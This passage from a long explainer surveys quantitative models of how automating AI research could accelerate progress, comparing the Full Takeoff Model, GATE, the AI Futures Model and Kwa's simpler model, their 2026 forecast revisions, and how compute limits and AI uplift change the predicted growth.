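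Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, which would rule out a true asymptote. That is only a weak reason to expect gradual progress, because a feedback loop can still produce enormous gains within a few rounds even if each round takes a fixed amount of time.

### Slower loops through chips and money

Better software runs on chips that a developer already has, so a gain can feed back into research within weeks or months. AI can also help improve hardware, but with longer delays. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes three loops and gives rough odds that each could sustain acceleration without the others, if people did nothing to slow it down.

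| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before research benefits | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Experiments and often retraining | 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and the methods for making them | Factories must make the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Robots must build factories and supply them with materials | 80% |

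The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because they are limited by how fast factories can be built and supplied. Chip technology has historically improved a great deal with each doubling of research effort, and twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many factories.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that chip technology already has a feedback loop, because better chips run better tools for designing chips. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a model of an intelligence explosion, which Ord retells. If AIs do the research needed to double computer speed, each doubling makes them think twice as fast and halves the time until the next, so growth is hyperbolic. The model leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that each doubling of chip performance has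 required, and the time it takes to bring a new generation of chips into production.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose a doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software 0.7 times and chip performance 0.5 times. The supply of AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is above the threshold. This is why Forethought adds the r values of the loops involved. Hardware loops also supply more compute for experiments, which a software loop with fixed chips can't do.

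In another slow loop, AI earns revenue that developers spend on compute. Customers pay for AI that is useful in their own work, while the software loop only requires AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration possible, in which algorithms improve faster and faster but the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not. That could happen if, for example, those abilities depended on data that better algorithms couldn't replace. The software loop would then bring in little extra money for chips.

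*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic feedback loops across a whole economy. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, this happens within six years when AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough, a requirement much like Tadepalli's capability condition.

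## Models that give every channel its own function, and a simpler rival

A forecaster has to calculate these loops together to turn them into dates. Three large models do this by giving each link its own function and working in small time steps, each using the results of the one before. They differ in how much they calculate and how much they take as given. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE simulate a whole economy, while the AI Futures Model covers a single AI company in more detail.

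### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson released the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 to estimate when AI could do all cognitive work, and how much earlier it could do 20% of it. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three take the same kinds of input:

output = productivity × F(capital, labour, effective compute, automation)

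Automation here means the share of tasks that AI can do. As it rises, compute can take over work that only people could do before.

In each step, the economy produces goods and reinvests part of the proceeds in capital and compute. Hardware research increases the computation that a dollar buys, and software research increases software efficiency. The resulting effective compute limits the size of the biggest training run, which determines how much of production and research AI can automate in the next step. The number of workers and their general productivity follow paths set in advance. A simple rule makes spending on AI rise faster once people "wake up" to AI's economic potential.

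Davidson used the method of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors to estimate the compute needed to automate all tasks. That report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. Davidson then guessed how much less compute would be enough to automate 20% of tasks. If the gap between the two is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, going from 20% to full automation takes four years, or less if automated research speeds up that growth.

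Davidson's preferred settings put full automation in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). When the parameters varied at random across many simulations, the median date for full automation was 2045, with 3.6 years between 20% and full automation. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. With updated inputs, the same equations give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so changing only the inputs moved the forecast by roughly a decade.

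### GATE and the decision to invest

The 2025 model GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) also takes its compute requirement from biological anchors and lets AI automate research task by task, but it treats spending as a decision. Its simulated economy divides output between consumption and investment based on the consumption given up now and what the investment should produce later. Expanding quickly costs extra, which keeps investment from jumping to its ideal level at once.

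A much simpler problem than GATE's shows why this matters. Suppose a developer who spends I on compute expects to earn B × I^w, where B reflects how valuable AI will be and w, which is below 1, allows for diminishing returns. Profit is then B × I^w − I, and the most profitable amount to spend is

I = (w × B)^(1/(1−w))

If w is 0.5, spending is proportional to the square of B, so a developer who comes to expect twice as much value from AI should spend four times as much, or ten times as much if w is 0.7. With w at 0.5, a developer who sees only a 10% chance of earning anything should spend 1% of what a fully confident one would.

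Spending therefore drives progress and also depends on how much progress investors expect. A forecaster who extends a past spending curve will miss a rush of investment after a breakthrough and a collapse after a disappointment. To include these effects, the modeller has to decide what investors believe. Investors who correctly foresee full automation will invest much more than investors who are unsure, even if the technology is the same.

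With its median parameters, GATE puts AGI, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither GATE nor Davidson's model was intended to be a reliable guide to what happens after AI has fully automated research.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025. The model has no separate function for spending. It takes the paths of the company's compute and human staff as given, and calculates how AI changes what they achieve.

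It divides research into two skills. Coding determines how fast a company can set up experiments, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. Coding labour and experiment compute combine in a CES function, with the mild bottleneck described earlier (a ρ of about −0.15), to give experiment throughput, the rate at which the company runs experiments. Research effort is then

R = research taste × experiment throughput

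If AI doubled throughput and made each experiment 1.5 times as valuable, research effort would triple. This effort raises software efficiency according to the earlier research equation. The resulting effective compute determines how good the next AI is at both skills.

The split matters because extra coding labour helps less and less once experiment compute is scarce, whereas better taste gets more out of every experiment. The model therefore has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

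Whether progress accelerates in the third stage depends mainly on taste. The forecasters estimated how much more value top researchers get from an experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how fast ideas get harder to find. When they let only taste improve and used median parameters, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone could not sustain acceleration. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter. Since the full model also lets compute grow, its outcomes range from superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher to an acceleration that fades and has to wait for more chips.

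The first version dated these stages using METR's time horizons. The forecasters extended the trend, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and worked out the corresponding effective compute.

The choice of functions strongly affected the dates. The group's previous model, built for the *AI 2027* scenario, put a comparable milestone, the "superhuman coder", in January 2027 with its median parameters. The new model put it in December 2031.

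| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI help before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting an oversight. In the old model, a permanent twofold speed-up in research would have doubled the growth rate of software forever, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. The old model also had a bug that overstated AI's help in the years before the milestone. Changes to the modelling moved the group's forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

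The forecasters said that only some of the model's parameters were based on data and that the rest were intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland moved the model's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. But Lifland expected faster progress after that milestone than the model did, and raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of it from 43% to 60%, partly because AI might also automate chip production and the rest of the economy.

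### Kwa's model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who found it very complex, built the model in METR's February note with only 8, in about 15 hours. It has two equations. The first is the research equation with Cobb-Douglas inputs:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can automate. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute. The factor 1/(1 − f) is the automation speed-up described earlier, applied here to human labour.

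The second equation makes automation depend on effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / (C × S))^v)

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of all research tasks, and v, the automation velocity, determines how steeply the S-shaped automation curve rises. Once most tasks are automated, each further doubling of effective compute removes about the same proportion of the remaining work.

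Rearranging the second equation gives the multiplier on human labour:

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C × S / E₅₀)^v

At high levels of automation the 1 hardly matters, and the multiplier becomes a power law like the one in the previous section, with v in place of u. The feedback's strength is therefore at most αv. In Kwa's ranges α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so αv is at most about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. The loop is therefore below the feedback threshold in every simulation, and software growth would slow if compute and staff were fixed. Kwa's very large gains depend on compute continuing to grow.

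Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions:

- Capability does not grow superexponentially by itself. Software efficiency instead starts out growing 5× a year.
- AI never automates all of AI research. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI does reach full automation of coding.
- Research tasks can't substitute for one another, so the tasks left to people hold up everything else.

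Other choices, such as Cobb-Douglas, are less conservative. Kwa also assumes that there is always enough AI labour for the tasks AI can do, so Kwa's model does not need the efficiency condition in Tadepalli's.

Kwa describes the remaining values as educated guesses taken from other models and from asking around. Kwa assumes that AI could automate 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. In the model, compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032 (Kwa also gives mid-2032). By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start.

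Much of the uncertainty about the date comes from v. At the starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). The table shows how long going from 50% to 99% automation would take if that pace continued, at the two ends and the midpoint of Kwa's range.

| 1/v | Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | From 50% to 99% | Years from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5× | 990× | 2.7 |
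| 2.85 | 17× | 490,000× | 5.1 |
| 4.2 | 67× | 240 million× | 7.5 |

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, v and β delayed 99% automation the most. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date was still 2034. Slow automation pushed the median date to 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. The relative weight of labour and compute made little difference, because automation makes labour grow quickly and compute is growing quickly too. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

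### What the extra detail is worth

The four models assign the channels as follows.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Rises faster after a "wake-up" | Chosen by comparing future returns with present costs | No separate function | No separate function |
| Compute | Depends on investment and hardware research | Depends on investment and hardware research | Given path | Given path |
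| Human labour | Given path, shares tasks with AI | Shares tasks with AI | Given path, with coding and taste separate | Given path, does only what AI can't |
| Automation | Depends on the biggest training run | Depends on effective compute | Separate curves for coding and taste | One S-shaped curve |

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model is its sensitivity to a single number, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less progress than the last. Changing it could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

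A small calculation shows how one number can do this. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take about two working years requires 12 doublings. If every doubling takes one unit of progress, the total is 12 units. If each takes 8% less than the one before, the total falls to 7.9, and if each takes 8% more, it rises to 19. The first few doublings look much the same in all three cases, and they are the only ones anyone has observed. The analyses of METR's data described earlier found that past time horizons can't show which case is right.

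The forecasters knew about the problem. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, reported that replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the exponential forecast moved up to 2030. Kokotajlo still preferred a superexponential trend, arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon.

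This sensitivity does not make the simple model right. If nobody knows whether long tasks get easier or harder for AI, a forecast should reflect that uncertainty, which removing the parameter can hide without reducing. Kwa replies that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the question, and that rough estimates of uplift can narrow the range much more. But Kwa's own v also links a measure of progress to the automation of real work, and nobody has measured it well.

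A more detailed model can also capture mechanisms that a forecast may need. Kwa's model does not model research taste separately, so Kwa offers it as a guide to when AI will automate research, not to how fast progress will be afterwards. If superhuman taste made each experiment many times more valuable, progress could be much faster than the model predicts. Unlike GATE, neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model can represent a boom in investment. That omission may matter little over a year or two, since chips and data centres take time to build, but it matters more for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

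The simpler model is easier to check. A reader can work out from two equations why 99% automation takes roughly as long as it does. That is very hard with 33 parameters, and the bug in the *AI 2027* model shows that even the people who build a model can miss an error. Kwa's result also suggests that a date in the early 2030s did not depend on the more elaborate parts of the AI Futures Model. However, Kwa took many of the parameter values from the same group of models, so the result does not independently confirm that date.

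### The updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times during the year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Together with new data, these changes moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

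In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about the shape of the trend. The update added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers.

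The group preferred coding uplift. The method extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. If uplift is 1.5, the excess is 0.5, and successive doublings of the excess take uplift to 2, 3, 5 and 9. The forecaster continues until uplift reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. This avoids having to translate test tasks into real work, but the uplift estimates it relies on are weak. The new methods made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

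### The test of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had come to regard as too fast.

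One surprising result does not refute a probabilistic forecast, and the figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR said it would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3× to 3×. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2× if AI accounted for the same share of the total. But in April, too, events had moved faster than the group expected, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

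Kwa's model would have done no better. The settings most favourable to a large speed-up are a labour exponent of 0.35, the fastest automation in Kwa's range, and half of all tasks already automated in January. With these settings and effective compute growing 13× a year, automation would reach about 81% by November and multiply human labour by 5.2. Software research would then be 1.8 times as fast (5.2 raised to the power 0.35). If software accounts for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. With settings in the middle of Kwa's ranges, it would be only about 1.1 times as fast.

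The low weight on labour explains this, though it hardly affected the date of 99% automation. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the most favourable case gives a speed-up of about 2. So a simplification that is harmless for one forecast can be a poor choice for another.

Lifland and colleagues kept their model for the time being, with the same probability distributions for its parameters, and discarded the simulations that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In the median case, AI's research taste had already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates were later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than in most of the simulations that matched only the November figure.

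Filtering is quick and keeps all the assumptions consistent, but it relies on the simulations that had seemed least likely. If the model underestimated the speed-up because it lacks some mechanism, the simulations that pass the filter will be those that compensate with extreme values elsewhere. For instance, if AI coding helps more than the equations allow, the filter may select simulations in which AI has unusually good taste. Since taste drives the later stages, the resulting forecast would be too fast.

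The group therefore compared the result with the simpler extrapolations described earlier. All the forecasters then concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

To explain why the model had been wrong, Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to its structure. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerned coding by AI close to the level of an Automated Coder. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reached a similar explanation by examining the feedback loop one link at a time. The link from better models to more research labour looked much stronger than Davidson had thought, while the evidence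 changed the estimates for the other links much less. Davidson also accepted that part of the faster progress came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, which made each unit of research effort more productive. Giving each link its own function helps with this kind of diagnosis.

Separately, the model may be wrong about what follows automated research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as one more research milestone. People who expect a slower transition often think it depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data on other kinds of work, and faster progress at Anthropic is not evidence about whether they are right.

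*AI Takeoff*, a forum post by ronbodkin (2026), presents a variant of the November model that splits research taste into judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at scale and judging whether a measured improvement has real value outside the tests. The second is harder to train because there is no quick way to check the answer. In the model, AI that beats top experts arrived in June 2027 when both kinds of taste improved at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 when the second improved at a sixth of that rate. The slower rate is a guess, and nobody has yet measured how quickly AI is improving at that kind of judgement.

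## What each view predicts from the same inputs

The large models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of a forecast comes from the formula. A small invented example that uses the same inputs throughout makes the effect of the formula easier to see.

Suppose a developer's compute has been growing threefold a year, for training and experiments alike, while its research staff has doubled every year and AI help has been negligible. (OpenAI's real figures for recent years are about fourfold and twofold.) With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research effort grows by

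2^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 2.4

times a year. If β is 1, software efficiency settles at the same rate, so effective compute grows 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 times a year.

Five forms fit this past equally well:

- **One trend.** Effective compute grows 7.2× a year, whatever the inputs do.
- **Independent factors.** Compute and software have separate curves, and the software curve continues at 2.4× a year.
- **Fixed multiplier.** This is the same product, except that an uplift of U multiplies the growth rate of software by U^0.55.
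- **Research function.** Labour and experiment compute produce research effort, which improves software with diminishing returns.
- **Compute only.** Research effort depends on experiment compute alone. An exponent of 0.8 fits the past, since 3^0.8 is about 2.4.

The table shows how much effective compute grows per year in each form when something changes. In the last two columns, uplift follows the power law U = E^u, with E set to 1 at the start.

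| Form | Compute growth falls to 1.5× | Uplift jumps to 4 and stays there | Uplift rises with capability, u = 0.3 | Uplift rises with capability, u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trend | 7.2× | 7.2× | 7.2× | 7.2× |
| Independent factors | 3.6× | 7.2× | 7.2× | 7.2× |
| Fixed multiplier | 3.6× | 19.6× permanently | Infinite after 4.5 years | Infinite after 8 months |
| Research function | 3.6× at first, then 2.6× | 19.6× at first, then 7.2× | Rises to 10.6× | Infinite after 18 months |
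| Compute only | 3.6× at first, then 2.1× | 7.2× | 7.2× | 7.2× |

### When compute slows down

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect growth to fall to roughly 1.5× a year. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. It put OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion and expected a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035, rather than 2030. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years requires growth of about 1.5× a year, before counting improvements in what a dollar buys. So far the slowdown has not appeared in the figures for the leading companies.

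If compute growth slows to 1.5 times a year, the one-trend forecast doesn't change until new data lower the trend. The product of independent factors gives 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6, because software keeps improving at its old rate. In the research function, software slows too. Research effort grows by 2^0.55 × 1.5^0.45, or about 1.76 times a year, so the total is 1.5 × 1.76, or about 2.6. The compute-only form gives 2.1, because it has no growth in staff to partly offset the slowdown in compute.

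A compute slowdown therefore hits twice when experiments need compute. Training runs grow more slowly straight away. Experiments also grow more slowly, but this takes time to show, because software efficiency depends on all the research so far. In the research function, software is still growing about 2.0× a year after one year and 1.8× after three. The forms are hard to tell apart at first:

| Form | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years |
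|---|---|---|
| One trend | 7.2 | 373 |
| Independent factors | 3.6 | 47 |
| Research function | 3.3 | 27 |
| Compute only | 3.1 | 18 |

A year of data would show that the single trend had failed, but it probably wouldn't distinguish between the other three views, since nobody can measure effective compute to within 10%.

A developer can also change the order of the two effects. Epoch AI points out that companies could keep raising training compute 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. That delays the slowdown in training runs but leaves a smaller share for experiments, so software progress weakens before the next models show any sign of it.

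If compute kept growing threefold but staff numbers stopped rising, only the research function would predict slower growth, settling at about 4.9× a year. The other forms would all still predict 7.2×. A period in which hiring and compute moved in different directions would therefore distinguish the forms better than one in which both slowed.

### A forecast based on compute alone

Whitfill and colleagues used the compute-only form to forecast METR's time horizons. They assumed that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute. Let ε be the percentage by which Y rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

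g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_S)

Once software growth has settled, g_S is λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. They also assumed that training and experiments keep constant shares of the company's R&D compute, so that both grow at the same rate, g_C. This gives

g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g_C

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If the formula is right, ε must have been constant too, and the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. The forecast therefore requires only the past ratio of the two growth rates, not separate estimates of ε, λ and β. This is possible because leaving out labour avoids the identification problem described earlier.

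Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so the differences between them come mainly from training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for each family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for models not trained with the best balance of size and data. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample. The researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

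The forecast of future compute is based on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and the assumption that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on that trend.

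The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was four years away arrives after six, and one that was eight years away arrives after fourteen. If ε also falls as compute grows, as the flattening in the test may indicate, harder milestones need disproportionately more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted such a curve as a check, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

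A variant of the model also includes human researchers, with labour making up 67% of research effort. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, slightly less than the original 50%. Labour makes little difference, despite having twice the weight of compute, because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6× a year, too slowly to account for much of the past growth. In the invented example, where staff double every year and compute triples, halving compute's contribution would cut total growth by about 40%.

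This extension includes only human labour. AI help could make effective labour grow far faster than 1.6× a year, and Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is conditional on no software intelligence explosion. Even without one, growing AI uplift would make the slowdown milder, and neither version includes this effect.

The projected dates are outdated because the growth rate of time horizons has since roughly doubled. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown could delay only longer horizons. The faster growth is also a problem for strict proportionality, because there is no sign that the growth rate of compute doubled too. New training methods may have changed how effective compute turns into longer horizons, or AI help may have made labour matter more.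 The central claim, about what happens when compute growth slows, remains untested because compute has kept growing fast.

### When uplift jumps and stays there

Suppose compute and staff grow as before, but a new model gives researchers a fourfold uplift overnight and AI help then stops improving. A lasting uplift of this size is no longer far-fetched. Kwa estimated in July 2026 that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers a more than twofold uplift. The estimate is based on an eightfold rise in the code they merged each day compared with 2021–2024, and assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was then.

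A fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by 4^0.55, or 2.14. With the fixed multiplier, software growth is 2.14 times as fast for as long as the uplift lasts, rising from 2.4× to 6.5× a year, and effective compute grows 19.6× a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* model used the same assumption.

The research function starts at the same speed but does not stay there. The growth rate of software is g = R / S^β. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the rule for how g itself changes:

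dg/dt = g × (g_R − βg)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The rates are continuous, so growth of 2.4× a year is a rate of ln 2.4, or about 0.88. Before the jump, βg equals g_R, so growth is steady. The jump raises g at once, but afterwards g_R is the same as before, because uplift is higher but no longer rising. The bracket is now negative, so g falls until βg equals g_R again.

| Years after the jump | Speed of software progress, compared with no jump | Software efficiency, compared with no jump |
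|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 2.06 |
| Eventually | 1 | 2.14 |

Most of the extra speed is gone within a year. The developer's software stays ahead by about four and a half months of progress at the old pace, but it then improves no faster than it would have without AI.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a more intuitive explanation by rewriting the research equation in terms of total research effort to date. When β is 1, software efficiency is proportional to that total. After the jump, each month adds 2.14 times as much effort as it would have otherwise. Research effort was already growing 2.4× a year, so work from before the jump soon becomes a small part of the total. The total is then close to 2.14 times what it would have been without the jump, but it grows at the same rate.

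If software growth had settled before the jump, how quickly the boost fades depends on how fast research effort was already growing, not on β. If effort had been growing only 1.5× a year, software progress would still be about 1.55 times as fast a year after the jump, instead of 1.29. β determines the size of the lasting gain. With β at 0.5, for example, software efficiency would end up 4.6 times as high as without the jump.

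To keep software progress at 2.14 times its old speed in this example, uplift would have to multiply by about 6.2 every year, from 4 to 25 after one year and to over 150 after two. A survey or a code count that finds a high uplift at one moment provides little evidence about whether uplift will keep rising that fast.

The same distinction applies to Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt specifies that this is the instantaneous rate of progress, setting aside diminishing returns. Applying it over several years would mean using the fixed multiplier.

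### Agents that can only reach the easy gains

Diminishing returns of this kind affect all research equally. Cunningham and Shetty describe another way for AI to produce a one-time gain, in which AI agents work by themselves but cannot make certain kinds of discovery. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while a robot can reach only those below a certain height. If λ is here the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

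λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The amounts spent on people and agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second represents the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and quickly pick nearly all of them. The tree then has 40% as many apples as it would if only people had been picking. From then on, each unit of human effort removes the same proportion of what remains as it did before the agents arrived, so the agents have lowered the curve without changing its later slope. This also means that running an agent twice is not worth as much as two people. Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but could not improve them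 further.

Their evidence comes from optimisation problems that people had already done a lot of work on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a model of similar size as fast as possible, two AI-assisted patches saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method that people invented during the contest, saved 21%.

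These examples are several model generations old. A better AI model can reach higher apples, so each release could bring another jump, and with frequent releases the jumps would look like steady acceleration. The apple model also leaves out AI that makes people faster, which Cunningham and Shetty expect to matter less in the long run. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast progress will be, but it does show why a burst of gains after one release is weak evidence of a higher growth rate, even if ideas in general are not getting harder to find.

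### When uplift keeps rising

If better models raise uplift, g_R rises too, so the boost no longer has to fade. With a labour exponent of 0.55 and β at 1, the threshold for explosive growth is u = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The table shows effective compute in the research function for several values of u, with compute still tripling and staff still doubling every year.

| u | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
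|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 7.2 | 52 | 373 |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 78 | 790 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 460 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 100 | Infinite after 18 months | – |

With u at 0.3, growth speeds up from 7.2× to 10.6× a year and then stays there. After one year the developer is only 13% ahead of where it would be without feedback, a difference that would be very hard to detect. With u at 1, which is also below the threshold, growth settles at about 80× a year.

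The row with u at 2 is not a reliable forecast, because it takes the formula outside its intended range. Greenblatt offers the Cobb-Douglas exponents only for changes of less than about thirtyfold in labour or compute. With u at 2, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies uplift by a hundred, and uplift passes 30 after about seven months, long before the formula reaches infinity. If a compute bottleneck set in beyond that point, growth would slow.

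Under the fixed multiplier, progress becomes infinite in finite time for any u above zero, because difficulty does not rise to offset the feedback. With u at 0.3, this takes about four and a half years. Modellers who leave out diminishing returns therefore implicitly assume an explosion, and those who use the compute-only form rule one out, in both cases without data on how much AI helps.

Feedback also makes a slowdown larger, because weaker models give researchers less help. If u is 0.3 and compute growth falls from 3× to 1.5× a year, growth in effective compute eventually falls from 10.6× to 3.2×. That is a drop of 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.44 without feedback.

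The usual conditions for an explosion assume constant compute, but growing compute can make a large difference near the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers research that AI has fully automated, with research effort equal to software efficiency times the stock of compute. With compute fixed and returns to research, r, of exactly 1, software grows at a constant rate. If compute triples every year instead, the growth rate of software triples every year too. Starting from a rate of 2.4× a year, software would improve about fivefold in the first year and 120-fold in the second, although the formula never reaches infinity.

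## Can researchers make up for scarce compute?

How far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the scarcer input limits the pace of research. When it is 1, the Cobb-Douglas formula holds, and above 1, research could continue with only one of the two inputs.

For lack of anything better, forecasters at first borrowed a value from factories. Forethought quotes Epoch AI using a σ of 0.7, which economists had estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With a labour weight of 0.55, that would cap the gain from unlimited labour at about 6.4 times today's speed. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate from AI companies themselves, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

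They also worked out what σ implies for a software intelligence explosion, assuming that AI has fully automated research and the stock of chips is fixed. Here a is labour's exponent, λ allows for duplicated work and β is the difficulty exponent.

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β is below 0 |
| Exactly 1 | λa is above β |
| Above 1 | λ is above β |

A β below zero would mean that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. Even a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. So in their model, an explosion is realistic only if σ is at least 1.

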